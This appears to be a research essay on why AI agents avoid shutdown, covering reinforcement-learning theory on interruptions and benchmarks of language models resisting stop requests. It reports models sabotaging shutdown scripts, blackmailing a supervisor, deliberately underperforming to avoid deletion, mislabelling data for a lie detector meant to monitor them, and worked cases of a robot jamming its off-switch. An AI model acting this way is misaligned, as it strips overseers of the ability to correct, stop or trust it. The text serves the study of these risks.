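Here V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state, and each signal is 1 when it applies and 0 otherwise. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step, γ is 0.99 and the next state is worth 100. When time runs out, the old target is 1 and the new one is 100. Newer software such as *rl-triton* (2026), a library for fast training on graphics processors, also gives a terminated episode a future value of zero but requires a continuation value for a truncated one.

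A supervisor's stop could fall into either category. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, recommend estimating future value after any early ending that the environment doesn't cause. Whether a supervisor is part of the environment depends on how people will use the robot. If supervisors will switch it off during normal work, it will earn nothing while off, and a terminal state represents that correctly. If the only people who stop it are engineers collecting data, it makes more sense to value the state as if the robot had carried on.

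### What happens when the two are confused

Treating a time limit as a real ending makes an agent shortsighted. Pardo and colleagues built a small grid with one goal worth 50 points and another worth 20. Each move cost 1 point, and every episode ended after at most three steps. The examples the standard agent learned from conflicted because they sometimes counted the rewards after a cell and sometimes didn't. By the researchers' formula, the 50-point goal is worth 12.0 to this agent from four moves away, compared with 44.6 if the time limit is ignored. The agent always headed for the nearest goal until the researchers corrected its value update, after which it headed for the most valuable one.

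The same correction let a hopper trained in 200-step episodes keep hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours. Another hopper, which trained in 300-step episodes and could see how much time remained, learned to dive forward at the last moment, since the dive gained distance and the fall came too late to reduce its reward. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also reports significant improvements from treating time limits as truncations, especially for two simulated robots that often reach the limit.

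Marking a human stop as a termination instead of a truncation can also make an agent learn to avoid it. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft while a simulated supervisor could press an emergency stop. Training started from a base policy that imitated an expert, deducted 1 point for each stop and penalized KL divergence from the base policy. In one test, they removed the deduction for stops, so the agent should have stayed close to the base policy. But when the software marked stops as terminations, the agent still learned to avoid them, and its rate of successful landings collapsed. Marking stops as truncations fixed the problem.

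This experiment is close to the supervisor's case, because the ending came from an emergency stop and the reward had no term for it. But the agent couldn't reach the button or the supervisor, so it could avoid stops only by flying differently. Pronovost and colleagues explain that an early ending prevents the agent from collecting its other reward terms, which is a different cause from a penalty on unseen states. An exact KL penalty alone shouldn't create this incentive, but their implementation also rewarded varied actions, which may have left the agent with a small gain from each extra step.

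In another test, the supervisor stopped the agent only when it descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained just to avoid stops stayed away from the ground altogether, while one with a KL penalty toward the base policy landed. Engineers often want a robot to learn from being stopped, since a stop may mean it was driving badly. But a robot may be stopped rarely either because it drives safely or because it stays where nobody can stop it.

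### Changing the assumptions

The robot's choices in the warehouse example depend on the size of the penalty. Suppose the penalty is P instead of 20. If running earns points and the logs contain only compliance, tampering is worth 10 − P, so the robot tampers when P is below 10. If the logs also contain delay, which is worth 5, the robot tampers only when P is below 5. If running is costly and the logs contain only delay, complying is worth −P and delaying is worth −5, so the robot complies when P is below 5. Lowering the penalty can therefore stop the robot from delaying when running is costly, but when running earns points it can lead to tampering, which is worse.

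Many pessimistic methods give every unseen option the same low value instead of subtracting a penalty from its estimated return. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example where an action absent from the data has a value of −1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, this equals the −100 value of HALT in the MOReL example. A robot that assigned this value to its first shutdown would accept large losses to avoid being shut down.

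But if the lowest possible value is zero, as in Cohen and Hutter's theory, it equals the value of being off. Complying is then worth 0 whether or not the logs contain it. If running earns 5 points, a robot whose logs contain only delay still delays, but it does so for the points. If the logs contain only compliance, or none of the three responses, all three are worth 0, and some other rule has to settle the choice, such as handing control to a mentor. This approach only works if rewards never fall below zero. If running can lose 10 points, the worst case is at most −10, so a robot whose logs contain only delay values complying at −10 or less and delaying at −5, and it avoids shutdown again.

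A penalty on actions alone doesn't affect the choice between complying and delaying, because braking and driving are both ordinary actions. The robot delays if running earns it points and complies if running loses it points, while jamming the button is still unusual. The penalty does affect the choice if an agent must shut itself down with an unfamiliar command.

So far, each response has been either in the logs or not, but a neural network can treat a new event as similar to recorded ones. Suppose the network gives each response a familiarity score k between 0 and 1, and the penalty is 20(1 − k). If the logs contain only delay and running loses points, the robot complies once k for shutdown exceeds 0.75. Similarity can also make tampering more likely. If the logs contain only compliance and running earns points, the robot may tamper once k for jamming the button exceeds 0.5. Jamming could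 score that high because the robot often pushes other objects with the same arm.

Li and colleagues' robot-arm experiments show that agents can generalize in this way. The researchers tested each agent on 50 goals absent from its training data, and many agents succeeded. But a new goal for a familiar arm movement is a modest change. A network might group an emergency stop with parking, since the motors are off in both, or with a collision, since both are sudden. The robot's behavior would depend on which grouping the network learned.

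### Many short episodes or one long life

The thousands of endings an agent goes through when trained in short episodes may teach it little about shutdown. After each ending, the software returns the agent to a starting state, whereas a robot that has been switched off stays where it is. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) describes agents that return to the start at random moments. The resets don't enter the value updates, so they don't change the best policy in a table-based learner. Such an agent can experience any number of interruptions without learning to seek or avoid them.

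If the software instead treats each ending as real, short episodes limit how much reward an agent can lose by stopping. With 1 point per step, no discounting and 50-step episodes, an agent loses at most 50 points by stopping, and only 5 if it stops five steps before the end. An agent that values an unlimited future with γ = 0.99 always has about 100 points to lose. The correction that made the hopper run for two hours therefore also gives an agent with positive rewards more reason to keep running. Engineers who want an agent to plan beyond its training episodes must tolerate this side effect or find another way to make the agent accept shutdown.

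*You Only Live Once* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that get only one attempt at a task, a setting it calls *single-life reinforcement learning*. Its example is a robot that has to retrieve an object from a building after a disaster. The robot may be familiar with the building, but it faces new obstacles and nobody can intervene. Standard methods often failed to recover from unfamiliar states. A method that steered the agent toward states resembling its earlier experience was 20 to 60 percent more successful on several simulated control problems.

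A single-life agent can't learn from its permanent shutdown, because it won't be running afterward. Unless people switch it off temporarily and restart it, its own experience includes only cases where it kept running. The method that helps it get around rubble could also lead it away from a supervisor, much as logs that record only delay lead the warehouse robot to finish its round. Data from other robots could correct this if they included shutdowns. Chen and colleagues' problem setting excludes human intervention, so their results don't show how strong the effect would be.

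### Training on shutdowns

Seeing shutdowns in training doesn't by itself make an agent accept them. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a test in which an agent crosses a warehouse through a narrow corridor. Halfway through, it has a 50 percent chance of being interrupted, in which case it stays in place and loses a point per step until the episode ends. The agent can prevent interruptions by first taking a detour to a button. An interrupted episode scores -100, while reaching the goal earns 50 minus the number of steps, so the detour brings more reward on average. An agent that explores the whole warehouse will have seen interruptions, uninterrupted crossings and the effect of the button, and will still get more reward by pressing the button.

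One remedy is to keep interruptions from affecting what the agent learns. Suppose a supervisor turns the robot back at a junction half the time. Going through is worth 10 points, being turned back is worth 2, and another route is worth 8. Sarsa, an algorithm that learns from the actions the robot took, values the junction at 6 and comes to prefer the other route. Q-learning, which assumes the best available action at the next step, values it at 10 and keeps using the junction. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that Q-learning is *safely interruptible* if it explores enough, meaning it still learns the policy that would be best without interruptions. Leike and colleagues point out that interruptions in this approach override the agent's actions instead of forcing it to stay in place, so the approach doesn't solve their corridor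 problem.

Another remedy is to let people show which response they want. *Parenting* (2019) trained an agent in a similar world by asking a "parent" to choose between short clips of behavior. In all 100 repeated trials, the agent's preferred policy after 50 queries did not press the button that disables interruption. The method assumes that the parent never prefers a clip of the agent avoiding interruption, so it would be less reliable for a robot that avoids shutdown by driving down an ordinary aisle.

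In the warehouse example, the safest logs for a robot penalized for unfamiliar actions include examples of compliance but none of delay or tampering. The robot then complies whether running gains or loses points, if the penalty exceeds the 10 points it could gain by tampering. The penalty itself makes the robot avoid shutdown when carrying on is familiar, stopping is not, and the penalty exceeds the points lost by running. The robot tampers only if running gains points and the penalty is either too small or the same for every option.

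Engineers could therefore record robots stopping on request in many places and during many tasks, so that a new shutdown resembles earlier ones. Each recording should either continue for a while with the motors off or mark the stop as terminal. If engineers keep only complete shifts when they clean the data, they delete the stops and leave only examples of robots carrying on. They should also leave out any record of someone disabling the button, so that tampering would be unlike anything in the data.

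Delaying a shutdown is harder to leave out of the data because it consists of ordinary driving. Unless the robot's state includes whether someone has asked it to stop, every log of normal work is also an example of delay. The state should therefore include this, so that driving on after a request is a different state-action pair from driving on without one. The penalty can then discourage driving on after a request without affecting normal driving.

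Engineers need to test agents on shutdowns that weren't in the training data. *ShutdownMod* (2026) creates such tests by replaying recorded work by AI agents and adding a shutdown request at different points. Fixed scenarios can leak into training data, and an agent trained on one might comply in that scenario because it is familiar but still resist a request that comes at an unfamiliar moment. To reduce this risk, developers can update the tests with new benchmarks and recordings as models improve.

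## What shutdown avoidance in language models is evidence of

In tests, some language models have avoided shutdown, but this behavior can have different causes. A model that keeps working after a stop request might be avoiding an unfamiliar situation, trying to finish its task, or acting as a person would if their life were at risk. Adding records of shutdowns to the training data should help if the cause is unfamiliarity, but it might do little if the model is trying to finish its task.

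### What each explanation predicts

If a drive to stay close to the training data causes shutdown avoidance, the avoidance should depend on how familiar shutdown and continued operation are to the model. A model should resist shutdown most when its training data cover continued operation but not shutdown, and resist less after training on records that continue past a shutdown. A stronger penalty for leaving the training data should increase resistance.

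If models avoid shutdown because they are pursuing a task, avoidance should fall when the task is finished, when someone else can do the task, or when the instructions clearly put stopping first. Whether the shutdown is a pause or a permanent deletion should matter only if it affects the task. Chin (2026) favors this explanation in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, attributing the behavior to goals combined with tools and an awareness of the situation rather than to a survival instinct.

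Language models also learn from text by people who value their lives, including stories about machines that value theirs. If models avoid shutdown because they imitate this text, the avoidance should depend on what the text contains and on the role that the prompt gives the model. It should be stronger when shutdown resembles death, and it could occur even when the model has no task to finish.

An imitator copies behavior from its training data, even if that behavior leads to unfamiliar states, whereas an agent with an on-distribution drive plans to stay in familiar ones. The two are easy to confuse because both depend on the training data. The warehouse robot's logs contain nothing after a stop, but a language model's training data includes many stories about computers that refuse to be switched off. Resisting shutdown may therefore be the familiar response for the model, and a KL penalty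 would help preserve that response.

The table shows how several changes should affect shutdown avoidance under each explanation.

| Change | On-distribution drive | Task pursuit | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task is already finished | Falls if stopping then is more familiar | Falls | Little change |
| The agent faces restriction instead of deletion | Falls if restriction is more like normal running | Falls only if the agent can still do its task | Falls |
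| Instructions clearly put stopping first | Falls if training covered such instructions | Falls | Falls if the model is playing an obedient character |
| Training adds stories of AI accepting shutdown | May fall | Little change | Falls |
| Training adds plain records of what follows a stop | Falls | Little change | Little change |

Only the last change clearly separates an on-distribution drive from both alternatives.

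### Unfinished math problems

Palisade Research, an independent lab, gives models a series of math problems and warns them partway through that asking for the next one will trigger a shutdown. A model counts as resisting if it still manages to answer later problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* summarizes the latest published version of the tests (Schlatter and colleagues, 2026), which covers 13 models. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs when the prompt didn't ask them to allow shutdown.

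Adding that request to the user's message lowered the rate to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 percent of runs when told that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task. Its rate was 2 percent when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but more strictly counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action let the shutdown proceed. Gemini complied in 7 percent of runs without an instruction about shutdown and in 84 percent when the prompt told it in advance to allow shutdown. When the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority and explained how to comply, Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs. With the same instructions, o3 and a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, also complied in every run.

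Gemini still complied every time, both when the team warned that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model and when the shutdown came after it had submitted its answers. The team concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the resistance better than a survival drive.

Palisade had tried its own clearer instructions and still found some resistance. DeepMind's team tested Palisade's wording and found it less effective than theirs. Palisade also found that telling a model it would never run again modestly increased sabotage in models that already resisted, as Zhang and colleagues note. But when one researcher rewrote the prompt to award points for allowing shutdown, a similar warning made little difference. He suspected the models were acting as though a hidden grader would score them on the task.

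Another critic argued that obeying a clear instruction doesn't show that a model has no reason to stay on. The model may recognize that staying on would help with its task and still give more weight to the instruction. One of the DeepMind researchers largely agreed about what had happened, including that the model was protecting its task, but disagreed about how much it should worry people. The researcher thought it mattered whether the goal came from the prompt or persisted across tasks. An instruction can override a goal from the prompt but might not override a persistent one.

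These results count strongly against a survival drive that overrides clear instructions, at least in the models DeepMind tested. They don't show whether the models avoided shutdown to finish the task or because of a drive to stay close to their training data. Training probably included many episodes that ended when the task was finished, and many in which the model followed a clear instruction. Stopping after the last problem, or after an instruction to prioritize stopping, may therefore be more familiar to the models than stopping halfway through.

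*Revisiting the shutdown problem* also points out that Palisade used a single task in which continuing did no serious harm, and that stubborn resistance came mostly from one model. Palisade has since tested a physical robot. According to Chin, the robot sometimes resisted shutdown even when instructed to allow it, though the instruction made resistance less common.

### Stop requests during ordinary work

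Resistance is much rarer when a stop request interrupts ordinary computer work. *ShutdownMod* reports 63,000 tests of seven models. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from a trusted operator. They failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests based on software bugs, 3.6 percent based on command-line tasks and 1.4 percent based on real sessions with developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7 percent on the command-line tasks.

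Without signatures, Qwen's rate on those tasks rose to 47.5 percent, and the rate for Fable 5, an Anthropic model, rose from zero to 23 percent. Some apparent resistance may therefore be doubt about who sent the request. When signatures were available on the command-line tasks and models still failed to comply, they called the request suspicious in 39 percent of cases and put the task first in 22 percent.

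In all three settings, models resisted least when told that the requesting team had cancelled their task. The task-pursuit explanation predicts this, because a cancelled task leaves the model nothing to finish. But in the developer sessions, three of the seven models sometimes failed to comply, and about 61 percent of those failures came after a successful signature check.

Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored at most about 1 percent of the genuine requests in each setting. In a separate test without signatures, it also obeyed 26 of 32 fake requests the researchers had hidden in files and other data. But it had the highest rate of self-preservation in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, SURVAIVAL, where stopping often meant deletion. If Gemini has a general drive to keep running, the effect of that drive depends heavily on the situation.

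### Protecting the agent or protecting the task

SURVAIVAL has 142 scenarios in which a simulated person gives an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to report its own fault or hand its work to a replacement. Zhang and colleagues tested 15 models from six developers. The agents showed self-preservation in 26.4 percent of 6,944 episodes, and in 70 percent of those cases the person never got the outcome they needed. Self-preservation rates ranged from 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

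The researchers rewrote 12 scenarios to change one condition at a time. The table gives the results for all models together, as percentages of all episodes. The last two columns cover the episodes in which an agent showed self-preservation and gave its own fate or its task as the main reason.

| Condition | Self-preservation blocked the outcome | Agent cited its own fate | Agent cited its task |
|---|---|---|---|
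| Original scenarios | 24% | 10% | 12% |
| Restriction instead of deletion | 12% | 3% | 12% |
| The work will get done without the agent | 16% | 10% | 6% |
| The person directs the agent's first steps | 17% | 10% | 6% |
| The person puts people at risk first | 17% | 11% | 6% |
| The outcome happens unless the agent blocks it | 16% | 19% | 9% |

Replacing deletion with restriction halved the share of blocked outcomes. Agents cited their own fate in far fewer cases but cited the task in just as many. Assuring agents that the work would get done reduced the cases in which they cited the task, but not those in which they cited their own fate. It's hard to explain this pattern with a single cause, since concern for the agent and concern for the task respond to different changes.

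However, the reasons a model states can be misleading. The reasoning of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was mainly about its own survival in 35 of its 79 episodes of self-preservation, but it told the person so in only 17 of them.

Some of the scenarios therefore kept the decision the same and changed who it would affect. When a high score on a knowledge test would lead to their deletion, agents gave wrong answers on purpose in 24 percent of episodes, compared with 5 percent when the score had no consequences. Agents also labeled transcripts for training a lie detector. They mislabeled deceptive transcripts in 21 percent of episodes when the detector would monitor the agents themselves, and in 7 percent when it would monitor another agent or a human employee.

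Other agents protected something besides themselves. A coding agent told to delete its memory showed self-preservation in 10 percent of episodes, but in 54 percent when the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. In another scenario, agents tried to save an ordinary software tool from a cost cut at least as often as they tried to save themselves. A drive to keep running doesn't explain why they protected the clinic's notes or the tool.

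An on-distribution drive could still explain why agents preferred restriction to deletion, since restricted operation is more like normal operation. Caution about unfamiliar actions could also explain some of the blocked outcomes, because in the original scenarios the agent had to carry out the step that would end or limit its operation. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent might not take such a step for the first time unless its mentor chose it. When the step happened automatically, blocked outcomes fell from 24 to 16 percent, as this explanation predicts. But agents cited their own fate almost twice as often, which such caution doesn't explain.

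The 12 scenarios share a similar plot, and the restriction version changes several sentences at once. GPT-4.1-mini played every simulated person. Each effect could therefore be larger or smaller in real workplaces.

### A treasure beyond the poison

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested agents in a simulated world modeled on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of creatures that compete for food. The agents used energy as they moved and died when it ran out. In one experiment, the researchers told each agent to collect a treasure to the north within 20 steps. One version of the world had a safe route to the treasure. In the other, the agent had to cross a poison zone, and the prompt warned that stepping into it would soon be fatal. The table shows how often agents complied.

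| Model | Safe route | Poison zone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 83% |

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on human text gives models habits of survival. Their results fit this explanation but don't test it, because the study didn't vary the training text or include models without fine-tuning. The reported percentages could all have come from as few as six trials per condition, so small differences between models mean little.

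Task pursuit could also lead an agent to avoid the poison. The three models that always complied made about half as much progress north as they did on the safe route, so some may have died before reaching the treasure. An agent that expects to die on the way has no task-related reason to enter the poison zone. Avoiding poison also isn't shutdown avoidance, because nobody was trying to switch the agents off.

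Another experiment suggests that the agents were partly playing a role. Two agents started with little energy and no food nearby, and either could kill the other for its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83 percent of trials, but in 17 percent when the researchers added a sentence telling it that it was a player in a simulation game. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials with or without that sentence.

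### Changing what models read

The best evidence for imitation comes from experiments that changed the training text. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional supervisor who planned to shut them down. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, rather than training rewards that encouraged the behavior. Most of the safety training consisted of ordinary chats, so when the models had to use tools, they fell back on what they had learned from their original training text.

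The researchers suspect that Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story might. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training on both documents about Claude's intended values and stories about well-behaved AI lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

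Their other results count against unfamiliarity as the main cause. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of the assistant behaving well in situations that closely resembled the tests. This lowered its average rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent. When the example responses also explained the assistant's values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. A much smaller set of conversations in which the assistant advised people about ethical dilemmas worked just as well, despite looking nothing like the tests. If the models had misbehaved mainly because good behavior was unfamiliar in these situations, the 10,000 close examples should have helped more.

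These averages cover blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, so they don't measure shutdown avoidance alone. A model that falls back on old training text in a new situation is reproducing familiar behavior. This isn't an on-distribution drive, because the model need not be trying to return to a familiar situation.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four language models from scratch that differed only in their training text about AI. They asked the models to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios, some about avoiding shutdown. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 45 percent of the time. Removing most discussion of AI lowered this to 31 percent, and adding documents about well-behaved AI to the ordinary text lowered it to 9 percent. After all the models received the same further training, the gap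 between the model trained on ordinary text and the one with the added documents narrowed but didn't disappear.

Because each question had two options, a model guessing at random would choose the bad action half the time. The 45 percent rate is therefore weak evidence that ordinary web text makes models misbehave. The drop to 9 percent is much stronger evidence that text about AI can make them behave better. The rate also fell, from 40 to 6 percent, on questions whose scenarios the added documents didn't cover.

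Researchers can also teach self-preservation directly. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on responses that argue against shutdown because it would destroy working relationships and unfinished work. The models then made such arguments in new scenarios. Imitation is therefore enough to produce self-preservation, although this doesn't show that imitation is the usual cause.

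A model's role can change its answer even when the facts stay the same. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models whether a company should replace one AI system with a slightly better one. Each model answered each scenario once as the current system and once as its possible successor. Thirteen of the models opposed the replacement as the current system but supported it as the successor in more than 40 percent of scenarios. The rate was 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 78 percent for a version of Grok 4.

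Describing the successor as a fine-tuned version of the current system lowered the rate by 9 percentage points for one version of Qwen3-30B and 17 for another. This is consistent with the model imitating someone who minds being replaced by a rival more than being improved. A drive to stay close to the training data might have the same effect if a fine-tuned successor seemed more familiar.

Some evidence counts against imitation. If dramatic stories trigger self-preservation, more dramatic prompts should produce more of it. But when Zhang and colleagues exaggerated the consequences in their scenarios into a disaster, blocked outcomes fell from 24 to 18 percent. The greater danger to other people may have made the agents more willing to comply.

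### Base models, fine-tuned models and KL penalties

Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned versions could show whether self-preservation comes from the pretraining text or from later training. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) compared Qwen3 models in this way, using 76 scenarios about shutdown avoidance, self-replication, deception and similar behavior. Each prompt ended with a short passage that either encouraged or forbade such behavior.

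| Version of Qwen3-30B | Behavior encouraged | Behavior forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 60% | 25% |
| Fine-tuned to follow instructions | 82% | 3% |
| Fine-tuned for longer reasoning | 73% | 4% |

Fine-tuning made the models more responsive to the prompt in both directions. The results don't show whether it also changed their default tendency, because every prompt pushed them one way or the other. Hoscilowicz also doesn't report shutdown avoidance separately.

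Fine-tuning may increase shutdown avoidance. Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that models with more training on human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown, according to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026). More of this training usually takes a model further from its base policy, so staying close to the base policy is unlikely to explain the increase. But the models were answering questionnaires, and a model's answers may not match how it acts when using tools.

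Self-preservation also occurs in models trained without a KL penalty. Lambert reports that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 without a reference policy. Zhang and colleagues had the model's reasoning for 231 SURVAIVAL episodes, and Kimi K3 showed self-preservation in 29 percent of them. In most of those cases, its reasoning was mainly about the people who depended on it.

Olmo 3.1 32B, an open model with the fourth-highest rate in SURVAIVAL, may be another example. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) explains that the developers used no KL penalty in the reinforcement learning of a smaller Olmo 3 model, but they may have trained the larger one differently.

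Self-preservation can therefore arise without a KL penalty during reinforcement learning, though a penalty might still increase or reduce it. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* reports experiments with KL coefficients of 0.1, 1 and 10. Coefficients of 0.1 and 1 gave essentially the same results as training without a penalty, while a coefficient of 10 created a trade-off between reward and avoiding bad outputs. But the experiments measured bad outputs in general, not responses to shutdown.

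### An experiment that could isolate the drive

These studies vary the instructions, the consequences of shutdown, the model's role or the stories in its training data, but none varies only how familiar shutdown is to the model. They therefore can't rule out a weak on-distribution drive that adds to the effects of task pursuit and imitation.

The usual training methods give little reason to expect a strong preference for familiar situations. Learning to predict the next word doesn't reward a model for keeping its future situations familiar, and a KL penalty applies to the model's choice of words, not to whether it is on or off. Pronovost and colleagues ran the closest test so far, using a simulated spacecraft, but the agent wasn't a language model, and they attributed its avoidance of emergency stops to lost reward.

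In a direct test, researchers could train several copies of one base model on the same tasks, rewarding stopping and continuing equally. Some copies would also train on plain machine logs of what happens after a stop, such as maintenance and restarts. The logs wouldn't show any agent accepting or resisting the stop, so the model would have no behavior to imitate. The other copies would train on the same number of logs about unrelated events.

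The researchers could then interrupt each copy during a new task. If unfamiliarity matters, the copies trained without the shutdown logs should resist more often, and penalizing unusual states during training should widen the gap. If resistance comes only from task pursuit or imitation, the copies should differ little, because the logs would not change the value of the task or the examples of how to respond to a stop request.
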